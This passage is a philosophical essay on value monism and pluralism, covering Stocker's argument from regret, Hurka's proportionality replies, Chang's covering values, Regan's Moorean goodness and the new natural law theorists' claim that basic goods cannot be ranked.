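| Choice | Better option | What the better option leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units for B, or the same 5 and 5 more | The same 5 and 5 more | Nothing |
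| 5 units for A or 10 for B | 10 for B | A's pleasure |
| 5 units today or 10 next week | 10 next week | Today's pleasure |
| 5 units from discussing philosophy or 10 from eating bagels | 10 from eating bagels | The pleasure of the discussion |

Only the first row is like choosing £10 over £5. Hooker (1996) explains that if we could have given someone one pleasure and instead gave the same pleasure plus another, we cannot rationally regret withholding the first, because we did not withhold it. Hurka thinks Stocker treats every choice between amounts of a single good as if it were of this sort.

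Hurka derives the regret from a general principle, the *proportionality view*, on which we should care about each good in proportion to how good it is. If we give B the ten units, we should be mostly pleased but also feel some regret about A's five. Brook (1996) describes a man who can rescue either five children or two from a burning house, and who saves the five. Most people would think, as the principle implies, that he should not be perfectly content about the other two, although he rightly compared the options by the number of children.

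Hurka calls regret "rational" when it is fitting, or appropriate to its object. This helps with Johnson's puzzle, because regret can be fitting when something good is missing, even if choosing it would not have been rational. The rescuer can wish the two children had lived without wishing he had saved them instead of the five.

Other monists have answered Stocker by distinguishing values from the things that bear them. Mason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites Peter Schaber (1999) and Justin Klocksiem (2011) as well as Hurka for this approach. Suppose one option contributes ten units of value through knowledge and the other five through pleasure. Someone who chooses the first can regret losing the pleasure, even though knowledge and pleasure bear the same basic value.

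How convincing this is depends on how the goods contribute their value. If pleasure matters only because it produces some further value, there is little to regret in giving it up for something that produces more of that value. But on a view like Moore's, which Tucker calls weak pluralism, pleasure is good in itself, so we lose something good when we give it up. Regret over lost pleasure therefore fits Moore's view as well as Stocker's, and gives us no reason to prefer Stocker's.

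### Whether the regret is moral

Mason objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Hurka has not explained *moral* regret. For a hedonist, only pleasure matters morally, and it doesn't matter whether A or B has it. If B gets ten units, there is more pleasure than there would otherwise have been. Someone fond of A may feel sorry for A, but there has been no moral loss. Mason allows that Hurka may still have explained our experience, if we tend to confuse this kind of regret with moral regret.

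Johnson similarly asks what makes it relevant that the lost pleasure was A's. Perhaps A deserved pleasure as much as B did, or A is a friend and B a stranger. But then justice or friendship matters as well as pleasure, so there are two values.

A hedonist can reply that A's five units would have been good in exactly the same sense as B's ten. If we could have helped both people, there would have been fifteen units instead of ten, and everybody would have preferred that outcome. The missing five units are a moral loss even by the hedonist's standards. This reply does not fully answer Mason, however, because it justifies regret about the *situation*, in which we could not help both people. Stocker never denied that monists can regret this. His argument concerns regret about having helped B *rather than* A, and helping B involves no loss of total pleasure compared with helping A.

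One of Hurka's two suggestions about this narrower regret is that we can regret the absence of the whole outcome in which A has five units and B has none, because it would have been good, though less good than the actual one. Taken alone, this allows too much regret, since having £5 instead of £10 would also have been a good outcome, and nobody should regret missing it.

Hurka's other suggestion avoids this problem. The outcome in which A gets five units is worse overall but better *for A*, so it is better in one respect even if there is only one value, whereas having £5 instead of £10 is not better for anybody. McIntyre (1996) objects that this makes regret depend on a kind of error, since we would be evaluating the outcomes by A's life and ignoring B's. Hurka replies that pluralists do the same when they regret missing an outcome that would have been better with respect to knowledge. The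 two explanations do seem equally good or bad in this way, but neither has to involve an error, because a person can notice that A did worse without forgetting that B did better by more.

### Persons as separate values

Stocker agrees that regret is rational in Hurka's example. He thinks this is because the example contains more than one value, even though pleasure is the only good in it.

Stocker compares it to a case in which he has to spend most of his free time with a sick child and rationally regrets not dividing that time more fairly between the child and his brother. He thinks each person is a separate locus of value, which is more than a separate location. He would have no reason to regret seeing the film *Fargo* at a theatre on 68th Street instead of 83rd Street if the pleasure would have been the same in kind and amount. But it usually matters morally which person we please or hurt,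 and he thinks monists cannot accommodate this.

The theatre example shows that being a different instance of pleasure isn't enough for regret. But monists can explain why people are different from theatres. Pleasure is always good for somebody, and it is good for the filmgoer wherever he sits. If A gets nothing, someone who could have had something good has gone without.

But if Stocker is right that A's pleasure and B's pleasure are two values, then there are billions of values, one for each person who can feel pleasure. This gives us no reason to think that friendship and knowledge are different in kind, nor does it show that the values lack a common unit. In Hurka's example, both people's pleasures come in the same units, and B's is twice as large as A's. If this is pluralism, then plural values can be commensurable.

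Stocker also argues that we should examine the function by which a theory gets from claims about what is good to claims about what is right. Suppose someone says that pleasure is the only good, but that a pleasure for one's own child counts three times as much towards what one ought to do. Five units for the child then outweigh ten for a stranger, by 15 to 10. Stocker would call this theory pluralist, because it gives different moral weight to equal pleasures. If we ignored the function, he points out, a theorist could make any theory look monist by putting its pluralism in the function. He suspects that Hurka's monist has a pluralist function of this kind, because a theory that considered only total pleasure would give no ground for regretting A's loss.

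Hurka thinks we should count a theory's values by looking at its claims about value. On his test, a theory is monist if it gives a single, uniform explanation of why all good things are good. If we care how pleasure is distributed, we might value equality in addition to pleasure, which makes two values in total rather than a separate value for each person. He adds that distribution is irrelevant when the pleasures merely come at different times or feel different. If permitting the regret is enough to make a theory pluralist, then Stocker's claim that the regret requires pluralism is true by definition.

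Hurka is right about this last point. Stocker has good reason to look for values hidden in the function, but he needs a test for them other than whether the theory permits regret. One such test is whether something changes what we ought to do. Weighting one's own child's pleasure by three passes this test, but feeling sorry for A while still giving the ten units to B does not.

### Different pleasures for one person

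Monists have more trouble when the same person would have had both pleasures. In an example from McIntyre, someone reads an Edith Wharton novel, correctly predicting that it will give her more pleasure than a collection of Wharton's stories. She might still regret missing the particular pleasure of finishing a story in one sitting, and she cannot say that the stories would have been better for somebody else. If only the amount of pleasure matters, the stories offered less of it, and the different character of their pleasure seems irrelevant. If the character matters too, we seem to have a second value.

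A monist can answer that finishing a story and following a long plot give two kinds of pleasure. Each is good because it is a pleasure, and each also has a feature the other lacks. The reader can then miss one kind while having more pleasure overall. But the monist has to explain why the reader should care about the distinguishing feature if it adds no value of its own.

Love for particular things suggests an explanation. A man may love both of his dogs only for their affection. When one dies, he misses that dog, including its odd way of barking at the postman, although he never thought the barking made the dog more valuable. So what we miss about a thing can differ from what made it good, much as a thing can be irreplaceable without being especially important. The reader could plausibly miss the pleasure of the stories, then, without counting the character of that pleasure as a second value.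 But it is also plausible that she values finishing things, so examples like hers give pluralism some support without proving it.

Another of McIntyre's examples helps monists more than she intends. A person who has eaten two bagels feels overfull and slightly regrets not stopping at one, though she still thinks two were better. McIntyre uses this to criticize Hurka's account of when one option includes another, since eating two bagels includes eating one. A hedonist can explain the regret easily. If the first bagel gave 6 units of pleasure, the second gave 4, and the discomfort took away 1, then eating two was better by 9 to 6, but eating one would have avoided the discomfort. The only further assumption is that pain is negative pleasure, as Sidgwick thought.

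If every rational regret revealed another kind of good, there would be a great many kinds. Johnson, who is sympathetic to Stocker's argument, notes that someone who has written the best paper she could may regret not having written a different one. The two papers would then have to be different kinds of good, and the argument could "pulverize the good" into ever finer kinds. According to Hooker, Hurka prefers a moderate pluralism with perhaps five, twelve or twenty kinds of good, which explains some regrets by differences in kind and the rest by lost instances of the same kind. Hurka's reason is that this theory is simpler and explains the same regrets.

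Brook agrees with Hurka that rational regret does not require plural goods, but doubts that simplicity settles how many kinds of good there are. When two scientific theories predict the same observations, the more complicated one may still describe what exists. He thinks that enjoying geometry and enjoying a peach are different kinds of good, though he is not sure how to justify this. His caution seems right. Hurka has shown that we can explain much of our regret without pluralism, so regret supports pluralism less, but pluralism could still be true. Pluralists can appeal to other evidence, such as the judgment that knowing a painful truth is worth something even if it brings no pleasure.

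### Weakness of will

Some pluralists have tried a similar argument from weakness of will, or *akrasia*, which is knowingly choosing a worse option over a better one. This is hard to understand if the worse option just offers less of the same thing. Martha Nussbaum and David Wiggins argued that only pluralism can explain it. Wiggins thought that the worse option has some attractive feature that "charms" the person into choosing it, even though she knows it is worse overall.

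Stocker rejects this argument, as Mason reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Wiggins's explanation depends on distinguishing between judging that something is better and feeling attracted to it, which a monist can also do. A hedonist might know that an early night will bring her more pleasure overall than another episode of a thriller, but stay up because she wants to know who the murderer is. She doesn't have to think that suspense is a second value, because we can feel drawn to something without thinking it more valuable. Stocker repeats in his reply to Hurka that regret after acting from weakness of will does not require plural values either.

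Weakness of will would in any case be poor evidence that goods cannot be ranked. The person in these examples acts against her judgment that one option is better, so she must have ranked the options.

### What the regret argument would prove

If all three premises of the regret argument are true, there is more than one value. It does not follow that the options are incomparable, because the argument is about people who have chosen the better option and know it. In Stocker's description of the case, the person believes she did what she should have done. If neither option were better, she would have a hard choice, but not the kind of regret that the argument requires.

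The argument does not show that plural values lack a common unit either. A person can miss what she gave up, as with the lost liberty Berlin described, even if both options have numbers on one scale. Brook thinks monists and pluralists would probably assign such numbers in the same way, by asking what a person would sacrifice for each good.

People may also feel regret when options have no ranking. Joseph Raz, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes someone who has to give up one of two goods because he needs money. He considers the goods incommensurate and would have regretted losing either. Since we can regret a loss in both kinds of case, we cannot tell from regret alone whether one option is better. According to *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (2015), some forms of pluralism are thought to imply that in certain situations we have reason for regret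 whatever we do. The man at the burning house is in such a situation, and he should still save five children rather than two.

Hurka's monist tells us to choose the greater pleasure, whoever enjoys it and whatever it feels like. Stocker replies that this shows only that the instances of "the value or values" are comparable, not that there is only one value. If he is right, comparability is no evidence for monism, and a pluralist can accept the better day at the beach without explaining away either good.

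The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Stocker among the philosophers who accept that some conflicts between values are irresolvable, though he thinks that many apparent conflicts are not serious or disappear on examination. He would need a different argument for the irresolvable conflicts, because the regret he describes is felt by someone who already knows which option is better.

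## Chang and Regan: whether a ranking of plural goods brings back a single value

Griffin's super-scale, Stocker's synthesizing categories and Berlin's vision of a fulfilled life each provide a respect in which people can compare goods that differ in kind. A monist will suspect that this respect is the very value the three philosophers claimed to do without. Ruth Chang thinks weighing plural goods requires a further value, though not the same one for every choice. Donald Regan thinks the property of goodness that Moore described is enough for all choices.

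### Covering values

Chang argued in 1997 that we cannot understand a comparison until we know its covering value, the respect in which we are comparing two things. Someone who says philosophy is better than pushpin, a children's game, may mean it gives more understanding, but probably doesn't mean it is better for hand-eye coordination. Cheese is clearly better than chalk as a housewarming present, even though people use "chalk and cheese" for things too different to compare.

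Most covering values have parts, which Chang calls contributory values. Philosophical talent, for example, includes originality, insight and clarity. In one of her cases, a judge must award first prize in a piano competition to Anastice or Beatrice. The judge can't justify choosing Anastice by her reputation, because the prize is for musical talent. Anastice's more delightful phrasing isn't enough either if Beatrice is the better musician overall, because phrasing is only one part of talent. A judge who gives up comparing their talent and picks Anastice because her uncle is paying for the event has switched to a different covering value.

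Chang thinks that every justified choice depends on a comparison like this. On her reading, Stocker disagrees, because he thinks we can justify choosing something just by saying it is good. Chang replies that "it will be fun" may justify going out to dinner instead of staying in to grade papers, but not if the dinner will be mildly amusing and the papers are hilarious. So even a reason that mentions only one option seems to depend on how the other compares.

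Some values do not apply to the things being compared. A candy bar, for example, is neither morally better nor worse than a pencil. Chang calls such pairs *noncomparable* rather than incomparable, and thinks that no real choice requires us to compare them.

### Mozart and the bad painter

People who think two things are incomparable most often point to how different they are. Mozart wrote music, Michelangelo painted and carved, and perhaps nobody can say which of them was more creative. Chang replies by inventing a very bad painter, Talentlessi, who was obviously less creative than Mozart. But Talentlessi's paintings have the same kinds of merit as Michelangelo's, though hardly any of each, so they are just as different in kind from Mozart's music. If difference in kind made Mozart incomparable with Michelangelo, it would make him incomparable with Talentlessi too.

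The comparison of Rembrandt with greeting card writers made the same point about the lack of a common unit. Chang's example extends that point to irreducible differences in kind. Anyone who thinks we cannot rank Mozart against Michelangelo therefore needs a reason that does not also apply to ranking Mozart against Talentlessi.

Chang imagines a line of painters from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the one before. She thinks that if Mozart is comparable with one painter, a slight improvement cannot make him incomparable with the next. Since Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, she concludes that he is comparable with every painter on the line, including Michelangelo.

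This second argument is weaker, because a slight improvement can be enough to take a pair out of a ranking. Suppose Mozart has 8 points of musical creativity, and a point in music is worth between half a point and two points in painting, with no fact about which figure in that range is right. Mozart is then worth between 4 and 16 points in painting. On every permitted weighting, he ranks above a painter with 3 points and below a painter with 20. He ranks above a painter with 5 points on some weightings and below that painter on others. A slight improvement that takes a painter from just under 4 points to just over 4 therefore turns a ranked pair into an unranked one.

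Chang would deny that the unranked pairs are incomparable, but the line of painters was supposed to prove that they are comparable. The example also answers her suspicion that people treat very unequal pairs as exceptions only to save the claim about Mozart and Michelangelo. These pairs deserve different treatment because one side is far enough ahead to stay ahead however we weight the two kinds of merit.

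Philosophers have at least four explanations of the closer pairs. Raz concludes from the small improvement argument that the legal and musical careers in his example are incomparable. Broome thinks that "better" is vague in such cases. Chang thinks the careers are on a par, meaning that they differ in value but the difference favours neither. She compares this difference to the distance between London and Glasgow, which is 345 air miles, not 345 northerly air miles. Regan thinks that either one career is better or the two are exactly equal, and that we are not in a position to know which. Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi on all four accounts, so the example of the bad painter does not help us choose between the accounts.

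### The dilemma for pluralists who rank

Chang also uses examples in which one option is much better than the other to find covering values that have no name. Sidgwick thought that nobody could weigh self-interest against the general happiness. Chang (2004), in *All Things Considered*, answers that it is plausibly better to save a drowning baby than to keep a pair of expensive Italian shoes dry. The rescue is better morally and dry shoes are better for their owner, but the rescue is also better when we take both into account. Chang concludes that morality and self-interest are both parts of a value that we have no word for.

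Chang doesn't think a value's lack of a name counts against it. Two secretaries in 1950 could have agreed that a boss who demanded sexual favours from an employee was worse than one who treated predatory behaviour as a joke. They would have been comparing the two men's behaviour as sexual harassment before anyone used the phrase.

But if such values exist, pluralists who rank goods seem to face a dilemma. If "better overall" refers to a real value, then morality and self-interest may matter only because they contribute to it, as monists claim. If it is just a name for the list "morality and self-interest", then it is unclear what makes the rescue better than the dry shoes, because a list doesn't include how much weight each item has.

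### Regan's single property

Regan takes the monist side of the dilemma. In a 1997 chapter, "Value, Comparability, and Choice", he held that for any two things, if we specify them well enough, either one is better or they are exactly equal. "A career in law" may be too vague to rank, but one particular working life in law would have a place in the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurable values counts Regan as a defender of strong commensurability. He ranks the options in every conflict by a single value, Moore's goodness.

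If Regan is right, every hard case has an answer that we have failed to find. Chang finds this hard to believe when people have studied a case carefully. She imagines a committee choosing between a metaphysician and a moral philosopher. The members have read all of the candidates' work, discussed it at length and collected opinions from across the country. They conclude that neither candidate is more talented, not that they are still unsure. Regan can reply that careful people also make mistakes, and that a very close ranking might easily look like no ranking. But he then needs a separate reason to think that the ranking exists, and that reason would have to come from the nature of goodness.

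Regan (2003), in *How to Be a Moorean*, argues that we need Moore's "good" to think of ourselves as agents. People often settle a conflict between two desires by consulting a third, as when someone who wants both to go for a run and to stay in bed considers her desire to be healthy. But she can also ask whether that desire is worth having, and whether her desires as a whole are. Another desire cannot answer these questions, because she could ask the same about that one. Regan concludes that an agent needs a standard independent of all her desires, and that Moore's "good" is such a standard. He admits that it is hard to say what this "good" is or how we could know about it, and suggests that Moore's followers believe in it "for practical purposes only".

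Even if we accept this argument, it does not imply that everything has a place in one ranking. Friendship and knowledge could each be a standard independent of what we want, which would make two standards. Even a single standard might not rank things. Regan says "good" is in some ways like "true", since truth is a standard for our beliefs that we did not choose. But "snow is white" is not truer than "grass is green". If goodness were like truth in this way too, it would only separate aims worth pursuing from aims that are not.

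A complete ranking requires goodness to come in definite amounts. The claim that it does is a further one, as with pleasure, and differences in quality might still leave some good things unranked.

Judith Jarvis Thomson denied that there is a property of goodness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on value pluralism, she thought that everything good is good in some way. Moore had offered "Books are good" as a possible, though false, answer to "What is good?" Thomson asked what anyone could mean by it. A book can be good to read, good for teaching philosophy or good for children, but she thought nobody could sensibly say that some books are "just plain bad things".

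This is close to Chang's claim that nothing is simply better than anything else. That claim doesn't refute Regan, because he can name goodness as the covering value in every comparison. Thomson's objection is more serious, because she thinks there is no such value. Regan could reply that she has shown only that we rarely talk about goodness in ordinary life. When somebody has to choose between being good to a friend and being good at a job, it is natural to ask in which way one is better, but the answer doesn't settle what to do.

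Monists also face a dilemma. Chang points out, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, that the simpler a monist's account of the good is, the less well it explains the complexity of our choices. But if the monist makes the good more complex, it starts to look like several goods. Moore's account is at the simple extreme, because he says goodness has no parts. We therefore cannot use it to work out how much knowledge is worth a year of friendship. We would have to consider the knowledge and the friendship themselves, just as a pluralist does.

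### What fixes the weights

Chang's 2004 paper is about the other side of the dilemma, where the pluralist must explain what makes one good count for more than another. The simplest reply is that the goods themselves determine this. A magnet and gravity can pull a nail in different directions, and the nail moves in a definite way without any third force that has magnetism and gravity as parts. Perhaps liberty and equality interact like this whenever a law affects both.

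Chang objects that this leaves too many facts unexplained. Suppose someone chooses between a cheap grilled cheese sandwich and a healthier plate of broccoli. If he has twenty dollars, the sandwich's low price has a certain weight against the broccoli's health benefits. If he has thirty dollars, it has a little less weight, and if he has fifty, even less. If only the values themselves determine how they compare, each of these is a separate basic fact about value.

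Chang also argues that values cannot themselves determine when they are relevant. Beauty is relevant to choosing a model for a clothing collection, even if the two candidates are equally beautiful, but not to choosing a philosopher for a job. If every value applied to every choice, the way forces always act, we could say only that beauty made no difference in either case.

Chang thinks the weights of values can depend on more than which values are relevant. She imagines that only you can save a child in Bangkok, at some sacrifice to yourself. Normally, the greater the sacrifice, the less the duty to help weighs against it. But suppose nobody in history has ever done more than duty requires, and a meteor is about to destroy the earth. Having somebody do so once might then be what matters, and if so, a greater sacrifice would make the duty to help count for more.

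Her example of graduate admissions, extended a little, supports her better than this one, because a critic can say that this story adds a third value, going beyond one's duty, without changing the weights of the other two. Suppose Alyssa scores 8 for originality and 5 for clarity, and Bertrand scores 5 and 7. If the department wants philosophical promise, and originality counts double, Alyssa leads 21 to 17. If it wants someone to edit the student handbook, and clarity counts triple, Bertrand leads 26 to 23. Their abilities are the same in both cases, but the weights depend on what the department is looking for.

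A purpose doesn't seem to fix the weights of different goods without some further value. The purpose of appointing a philosopher doesn't settle whether originality matters more than clarity. The purpose of appointing the best philosopher does, but only because we already have some idea of what makes a philosopher good. Nor can the purpose simply be a set of weights, such as two to one. Two committee members can share the aim of finding the most promising student and still disagree about how much clarity matters. If the aim were the weights, they would have different aims rather than a disagreement about how to achieve the same one.

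Chang concludes that the weights of different values come from a more comprehensive value, which includes them as parts and has some content beyond the weights themselves. She compares it to the picture on a jigsaw puzzle, which determines where each piece goes.

Chang does not think that "value" in general, or "what there is most reason to do", can be that picture. She argues that these are only headings under which we group considerations, and that they do not rank those considerations any more than the concept of colour ranks red and blue. This would be a problem for Regan if his "good" were such a heading. He could reply that the concept of length does not rank two sticks either, but one stick still has more length than the other. He and Chang disagree about whether goodness is more like colour or more like length.

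### How much a comprehensive value explains

Chang admits that she cannot say what makes several values parts of a larger one. She calls this a "profound mystery", but adds that it is equally mysterious for familiar values such as beauty, and that this does not lead anyone to doubt that beauty exists.

Some critics suspect that Chang's nameless values are "Frankenstein" values, which philosophers have stitched together because they want unity. Chang has a test for telling genuine nameless values from these. If someone asked which is best, a corkscrew for its usefulness, a quadratic equation for its beauty or sea urchin sushi for its taste, we would not know where to begin. We could decide that mathematical beauty counts ten times as much as taste, but we would be inventing that weighting.

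The judges of the Miss America pageant also combine different qualities, including talent, articulateness and poise in a swimsuit. But Chang thinks they may be trying to capture a single, rather dated idea of femininity. If so, a judge who made poise in a swimsuit 90 percent of the score would misunderstand that idea, not just choose a different formula. On this test, a comprehensive value is real if people can make mistakes about the weights.

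The test is a good way to find out whether there are correct weights, but it doesn't show that a further value makes them correct. A pluralist can say it is simply true that saving a baby outweighs ruining a pair of shoes, and that someone who denies this is mistaken about babies and shoes. On this view, "better overall" includes both the list of values and facts about how they compare, but no additional value.

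Chang would answer that this brings back all the separate facts about twenty, thirty and fifty dollars. The pluralist can reduce their number with a general principle, such as "the more money you have, the less cost matters". She thinks this stops explaining too early, because a more comprehensive value could explain the principle as well. But until someone can say how the value of a good lunch determines the exchange rate between price and health, we have only replaced an unexplained rate with an unexplained value. Leaving one thing unexplained instead of many is some progress and may be a reason to look for comprehensive values, but it doesn't show that every correct ranking depends on such a value.

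Chang makes an exception for dominance, which does not require weighing goods against each other. A-plus has the same friendship as A and more knowledge, so it is better than A even if there is no comprehensive value. At least some rankings of plural goods therefore avoid the dilemma.

### Whether "better overall" is a further good

The decathlon, which Chang mentions in a note, has ten events and a formula for combining the results. Being the best decathlete is not an eleventh event. If it were, the officials would have to award points for it, add them to the total and work out again who was best. We can make the same mistake of counting twice with goods. A-plus has 3 points of friendship and 2 of knowledge, for a total of 5. If we counted its overall goodness as a third good worth 5 points, the total would be 10, because we would have counted the friendship and knowledge twice.

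Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz, who defended dominance against Chang's example of an unbalanced life, propose as a working hypothesis for pluralists that a thing's overall value depends only on how it does in each dimension of value. If two lives are alike in friendship, knowledge and every other good, then neither can be better overall. Overall value would then differ from a further good, which could presumably vary on its own, as pleasure can when friendship and knowledge stay the same. The hypothesis is compatible with Chang's view that weights can change when the goods do not, if each covering value has its own rule for combining the dimensions. Two students with the same originality, clarity and so on have the same philosophical promise and are equally good editors, although the abilities carry different weights in promise and in editing.

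A monist can accept all this, because Moore and Regan think goodness is the property that makes friendship and knowledge good, not another good alongside them. So the disagreement is about whether friendship matters because it makes a life better overall, or the other way around.

Philosophical talent seems to get its worth from its parts. Chang says that one value is part of another when having the first helps to constitute having the second. A philosopher's talent consists of her originality, insight, clarity and so on. If talent is worth having because these are worth having, then they do not get their worth from it, and so it is not the kind of value that monists believe in. In a student handbook, by contrast, clarity matters mostly because it makes the handbook useful. A covering value can therefore be the source of its parts' worth, but comparison does not require it to be.

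Even if every covering value were a source of worth, monism would need one of them to cover everything. James Okapal, a critic of Chang's account, describes her as holding that a single comprehensive value resolves each choice, but different values could resolve different choices. Chang also thinks that some goods have no covering value in common. If we are choosing a friend's birthday present, and consider only the literary merits of *Pride and Prejudice* and the sartorial merits of a chiffon scarf, she thinks there is no respect in which either is better. We have to ask something else, such as which the friend would like more.

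This defence of pluralism has a weak point. Chang says that, while writing her paper, she might wonder whether she should be working to combat world hunger. What matters in writing the paper is making progress on a philosophical question, while what matters in fighting hunger is relieving suffering. But she doesn't settle how people decide which of these situations to be in. If they compare the two, they need a value that covers both, and the next such decision may need a wider one. This could end in one value that covers everything, as Regan believes, or in a choice that no comparison can justify.

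A pluralist can avoid both outcomes by treating "better overall" as a relation between options that holds because of the goods they contain. There can then be a true answer about whether to write the paper or fight hunger, even if the two share no further value. The rule "friendship first, with knowledge to break ties" already ranks every combination of those two goods without a third. This makes pluralism easier to defend than Chang's comprehensive values do, because it works however broad the comparisons become. But some facts about which goods outweigh others will have no deeper explanation. Regan has a similar problem, because he can explain why one thing has more of a simple property than another only by describing the two things.

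Our ability to rank plural goods is therefore no evidence for monism. Chang suggested in 2013 that the debate between monists and pluralists probably depends on how to count values, and that philosophers have made little progress on that question. Regan and a pluralist could agree on how to rank every pair of options, from the baby and the shoes to the hardest career choice, and still disagree about whether they were comparing amounts of one value or several.

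## The new natural law claim that basic goods cannot be ranked

Chang and Regan disagree about how many values there are, but both think people can rank goods as different as friendship and knowledge. The new natural law theorists deny this. Germain Grisez, John Finnis and Joseph Boyle developed their theory from the 1960s onwards, drawing on the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. They hold that some kinds of action, such as intentionally killing noncombatants, are always wrong, however much good would result. Consequentialists, who judge actions by the good and bad they bring about, would allow exceptions. The new natural law theorists answer that in any real choice neither option is "the greater good", so the greater good cannot justify an exception.

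### Two claims about the basic goods

To find the basic goods, Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987), in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, take an action and keep asking why someone would do it. A woman might enter a race to win the prize money, want the money for an operation, and want the operation for the sake of her health. She needs no further reason to want to be healthy, so health is a basic good. They arrive at seven kinds of basic good:

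- life and health
- knowledge and the experience of beauty
- skilful work and play
- friendship and peace with other people
- inner peace
- harmony between one's judgments, choices and actions
- harmony with God or some other source of meaning beyond the human

New natural law theorists leave pleasure off their list of basic goods because they think it gives us a reason to act only as part of one of those goods, such as inner peace.

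Their first claim is that no basic good, "considered precisely as such", is better than another. They argue for it roughly as follows:

1. Two goods are commensurable only if they are the same kind of good or both reduce to something more basic that measures them.
2. If they were the same kind of good, they would not be two different basic goods.
3. If they reduced to something more basic, they would not be basic.
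4. So they are incommensurable, and neither is better than the other.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from the meaning of "basic", and step 1 is plausible if "commensurable" means having a common unit. But the second half of step 4 doesn't follow, because the rule "friendship first, with knowledge to break ties" ranks two goods without a common measure. Grisez and his co-authors could reply that no such rule is correct, but they would need a reason besides the lack of a common measure.

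Even if no basic good is better than another as such, this may not affect many choices. Griffin compared particular amounts of goods, so he could agree that friendship as such is no better than knowledge as such and still rank a week with an old friend above a week spent memorizing bus timetables.

The second claim rules this out. It is about the particular benefits people choose between, and it applies even when both are instances of the same good. Someone choosing between a beach holiday and a mountain holiday may want either for the same reasons, but each has some appeal that the other lacks. Grisez and colleagues therefore call the two holidays incommensurable, and admit that they sometimes confused this claim with the first in earlier work.

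Robert Koons points out in *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence* that the new natural lawyers' case against consequentialism requires the claim that particular options cannot be ranked, while many of their arguments concern only goods in the abstract. He quotes Robert George, a member of the school, who wrote in 1999 that nobody can weigh "basic values and their particular instantiations" by an objective standard. George's statement rules out ranking them as well as measuring them in a common unit. Finnis concludes in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) that the instruction to maximize net good is "senseless".

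Koons accepts the weaker view that *some* pairs of options have no ranking. He also notes that the new natural law theorists do not think every choice is arbitrary. They allow people to prefer an option because they feel more drawn to it, because it fits their earlier commitments, because the alternative would break a moral rule, or because one good is necessary for getting the other. For example, a person can reasonably protect her eyesight before visiting an art gallery, since she needs it to see the paintings. But they deny that she could ever choose one option because it contains more good overall than an option that offers something different.

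### The hidden premise about what makes an option better

The argument about the two holidays has this form:

1. Each option has an appeal that the other lacks.
2. So neither option contains all the good of the other and more.
3. So neither option is better.

The step from 2 to 3 also requires the premise that one option is better than another *only* if it dominates the other, meaning that it contains all the good of the other and more. Pluralists usually accept that dominance is enough to make an option better, but this premise makes it necessary as well.

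Boyle, Grisez and Finnis (1990), in *Incoherence and Consequentialism (or Proportionalism)*, openly state the premise that an unqualifiedly greater good, "by the very logic of commensuration, includes whatever it is greater than". They don't object to ruling out an option when another option includes it. If one house has everything a buyer likes about a second house, plus a garden, and nothing counts against it, the buyer can rule out the second house.

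The premise gives familiar results for options A, B and A-plus, but less familiar results for other pairs. In the table, each pair of scores lists friendship first and knowledge second.

| First option | Second option | Better, if only inclusion counts |
|---|---|---|
| A-plus (3,2) | A (3,1) | A-plus |
| A (3,1) | B (1,3) | Neither |
| A-plus (3,2) | B (1,3) | Neither |
| A very deep friendship and little knowledge (100,1) | A slight friendship and a little more knowledge (1,2) | Neither |
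| Saving five children | Saving two other children | Neither |

Many pluralists would agree about the first three rows. The fourth is hard to believe, because one extra point of knowledge prevents 99 extra points of friendship from making a life better. In the last row, the two children are not among the five, so saving the five does not include the good of saving the two. The new natural law theorists could still tell a rescuer to save the five, but they would have to appeal to a moral norm instead of to the greater good.

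Even the first row depends on the assumption that A-plus contains the same friendship as A, because otherwise A-plus would not include A. If the friend is different, then by the argument about the two holidays each option has something the other lacks, and A-plus is no longer better.

The premise that a better option must include the good of the worse one also doesn't follow from the logic of commensuration. Ten kilograms is a greater weight than five, but a ten-kilogram sack of rice does not contain a five-kilogram sack of flour. Similarly, in Thomas Hurka's example of giving ten units of pleasure to one person or five to another, the larger pleasure does not include the smaller. If inclusion were necessary for being better, most options would be unranked even if pleasure were the only good. The premise therefore doesn't explain why a plurality of goods in particular would prevent ranking.

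Finnis himself seems to rank some things above others that they do not include. A participant in University at Buffalo's *Sanctity of Life and Future of Value Arguments* (2024), a discussion of Christopher Tollefsen's work, says Finnis thinks it is normally better to understand what his book says than to know how many words are in it. A reader can understand every argument in the book without knowing the number of words. If understanding the book is still better, then one thing can be better than another without including it.

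Perhaps the premise seems plausible because "unqualifiedly greater" can mean "greater in every respect". In that sense, it is trivially true that B is not unqualifiedly greater than A, since A has more friendship. Boyle and colleagues contrast being unqualifiedly greater with being greater only in some specific respect. But an option might also be better *overall* despite being worse in one respect, and Griffin, Stocker and Chang defend this kind of ranking. Someone who denies that such rankings exist needs an argument that does not assume the premise.

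### The argument from free choice

Boyle, Grisez and Olaf Tollefsen offered an argument for incomparability in *Free Choice* (1976). As Koons reconstructs it, a person who chooses freely could have chosen either option, and either choice would have been intelligible. Knowingly choosing a worse option would not be intelligible, so neither option can be better as the person understands them. Since the options are rarely exactly equal, they must usually be incomparable. *Free Choice* describes the person as "making commensurable what was not commensurable" by choosing.

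Grisez (1977) used a similar argument against consequentialism in *Choice and Consequentialism*. He developed it at greater length in *Against Consequentialism* (1978), which the notes on his papers in *Moral Absolutes vs. Utilitarianism/Consequentialism/Proportionalism* call his more considered statement. In the short version, a consequentialist says we ought to choose the greater good, but "ought" has a point only if we could choose otherwise. If one option promised measurably more good, we would have every reason to choose it that we had to choose the other, and more. Nobody could then deliberately choose the lesser good, so nobody could do wrong.

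Grisez says this argument requires only the ordinary facts of deliberation, not a belief in free will. People deliberate when incompatible options attract them and they have no settled principle for choosing between them. He thinks "greater good" has no definite meaning for them until they have chosen. On his account, consequentialists who feel sure which good is greater have already weighted the goods through their own earlier commitments, and they mistake those weights for facts about the options.

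Robert McKim and Peter Simpson replied with the example of Jane, a utilitarian who can spend her money on a second house or on famine relief. She judges that relief would do more good, but wants the house and buys it. Boyle and colleagues accept that she could do this on impulse, but deny that she could have a reason to buy the house while knowing that relief was the unqualifiedly greater good. If the house would bring her family closer together on holidays, relief does not include everything the house offers, and the two goods are "simply different".

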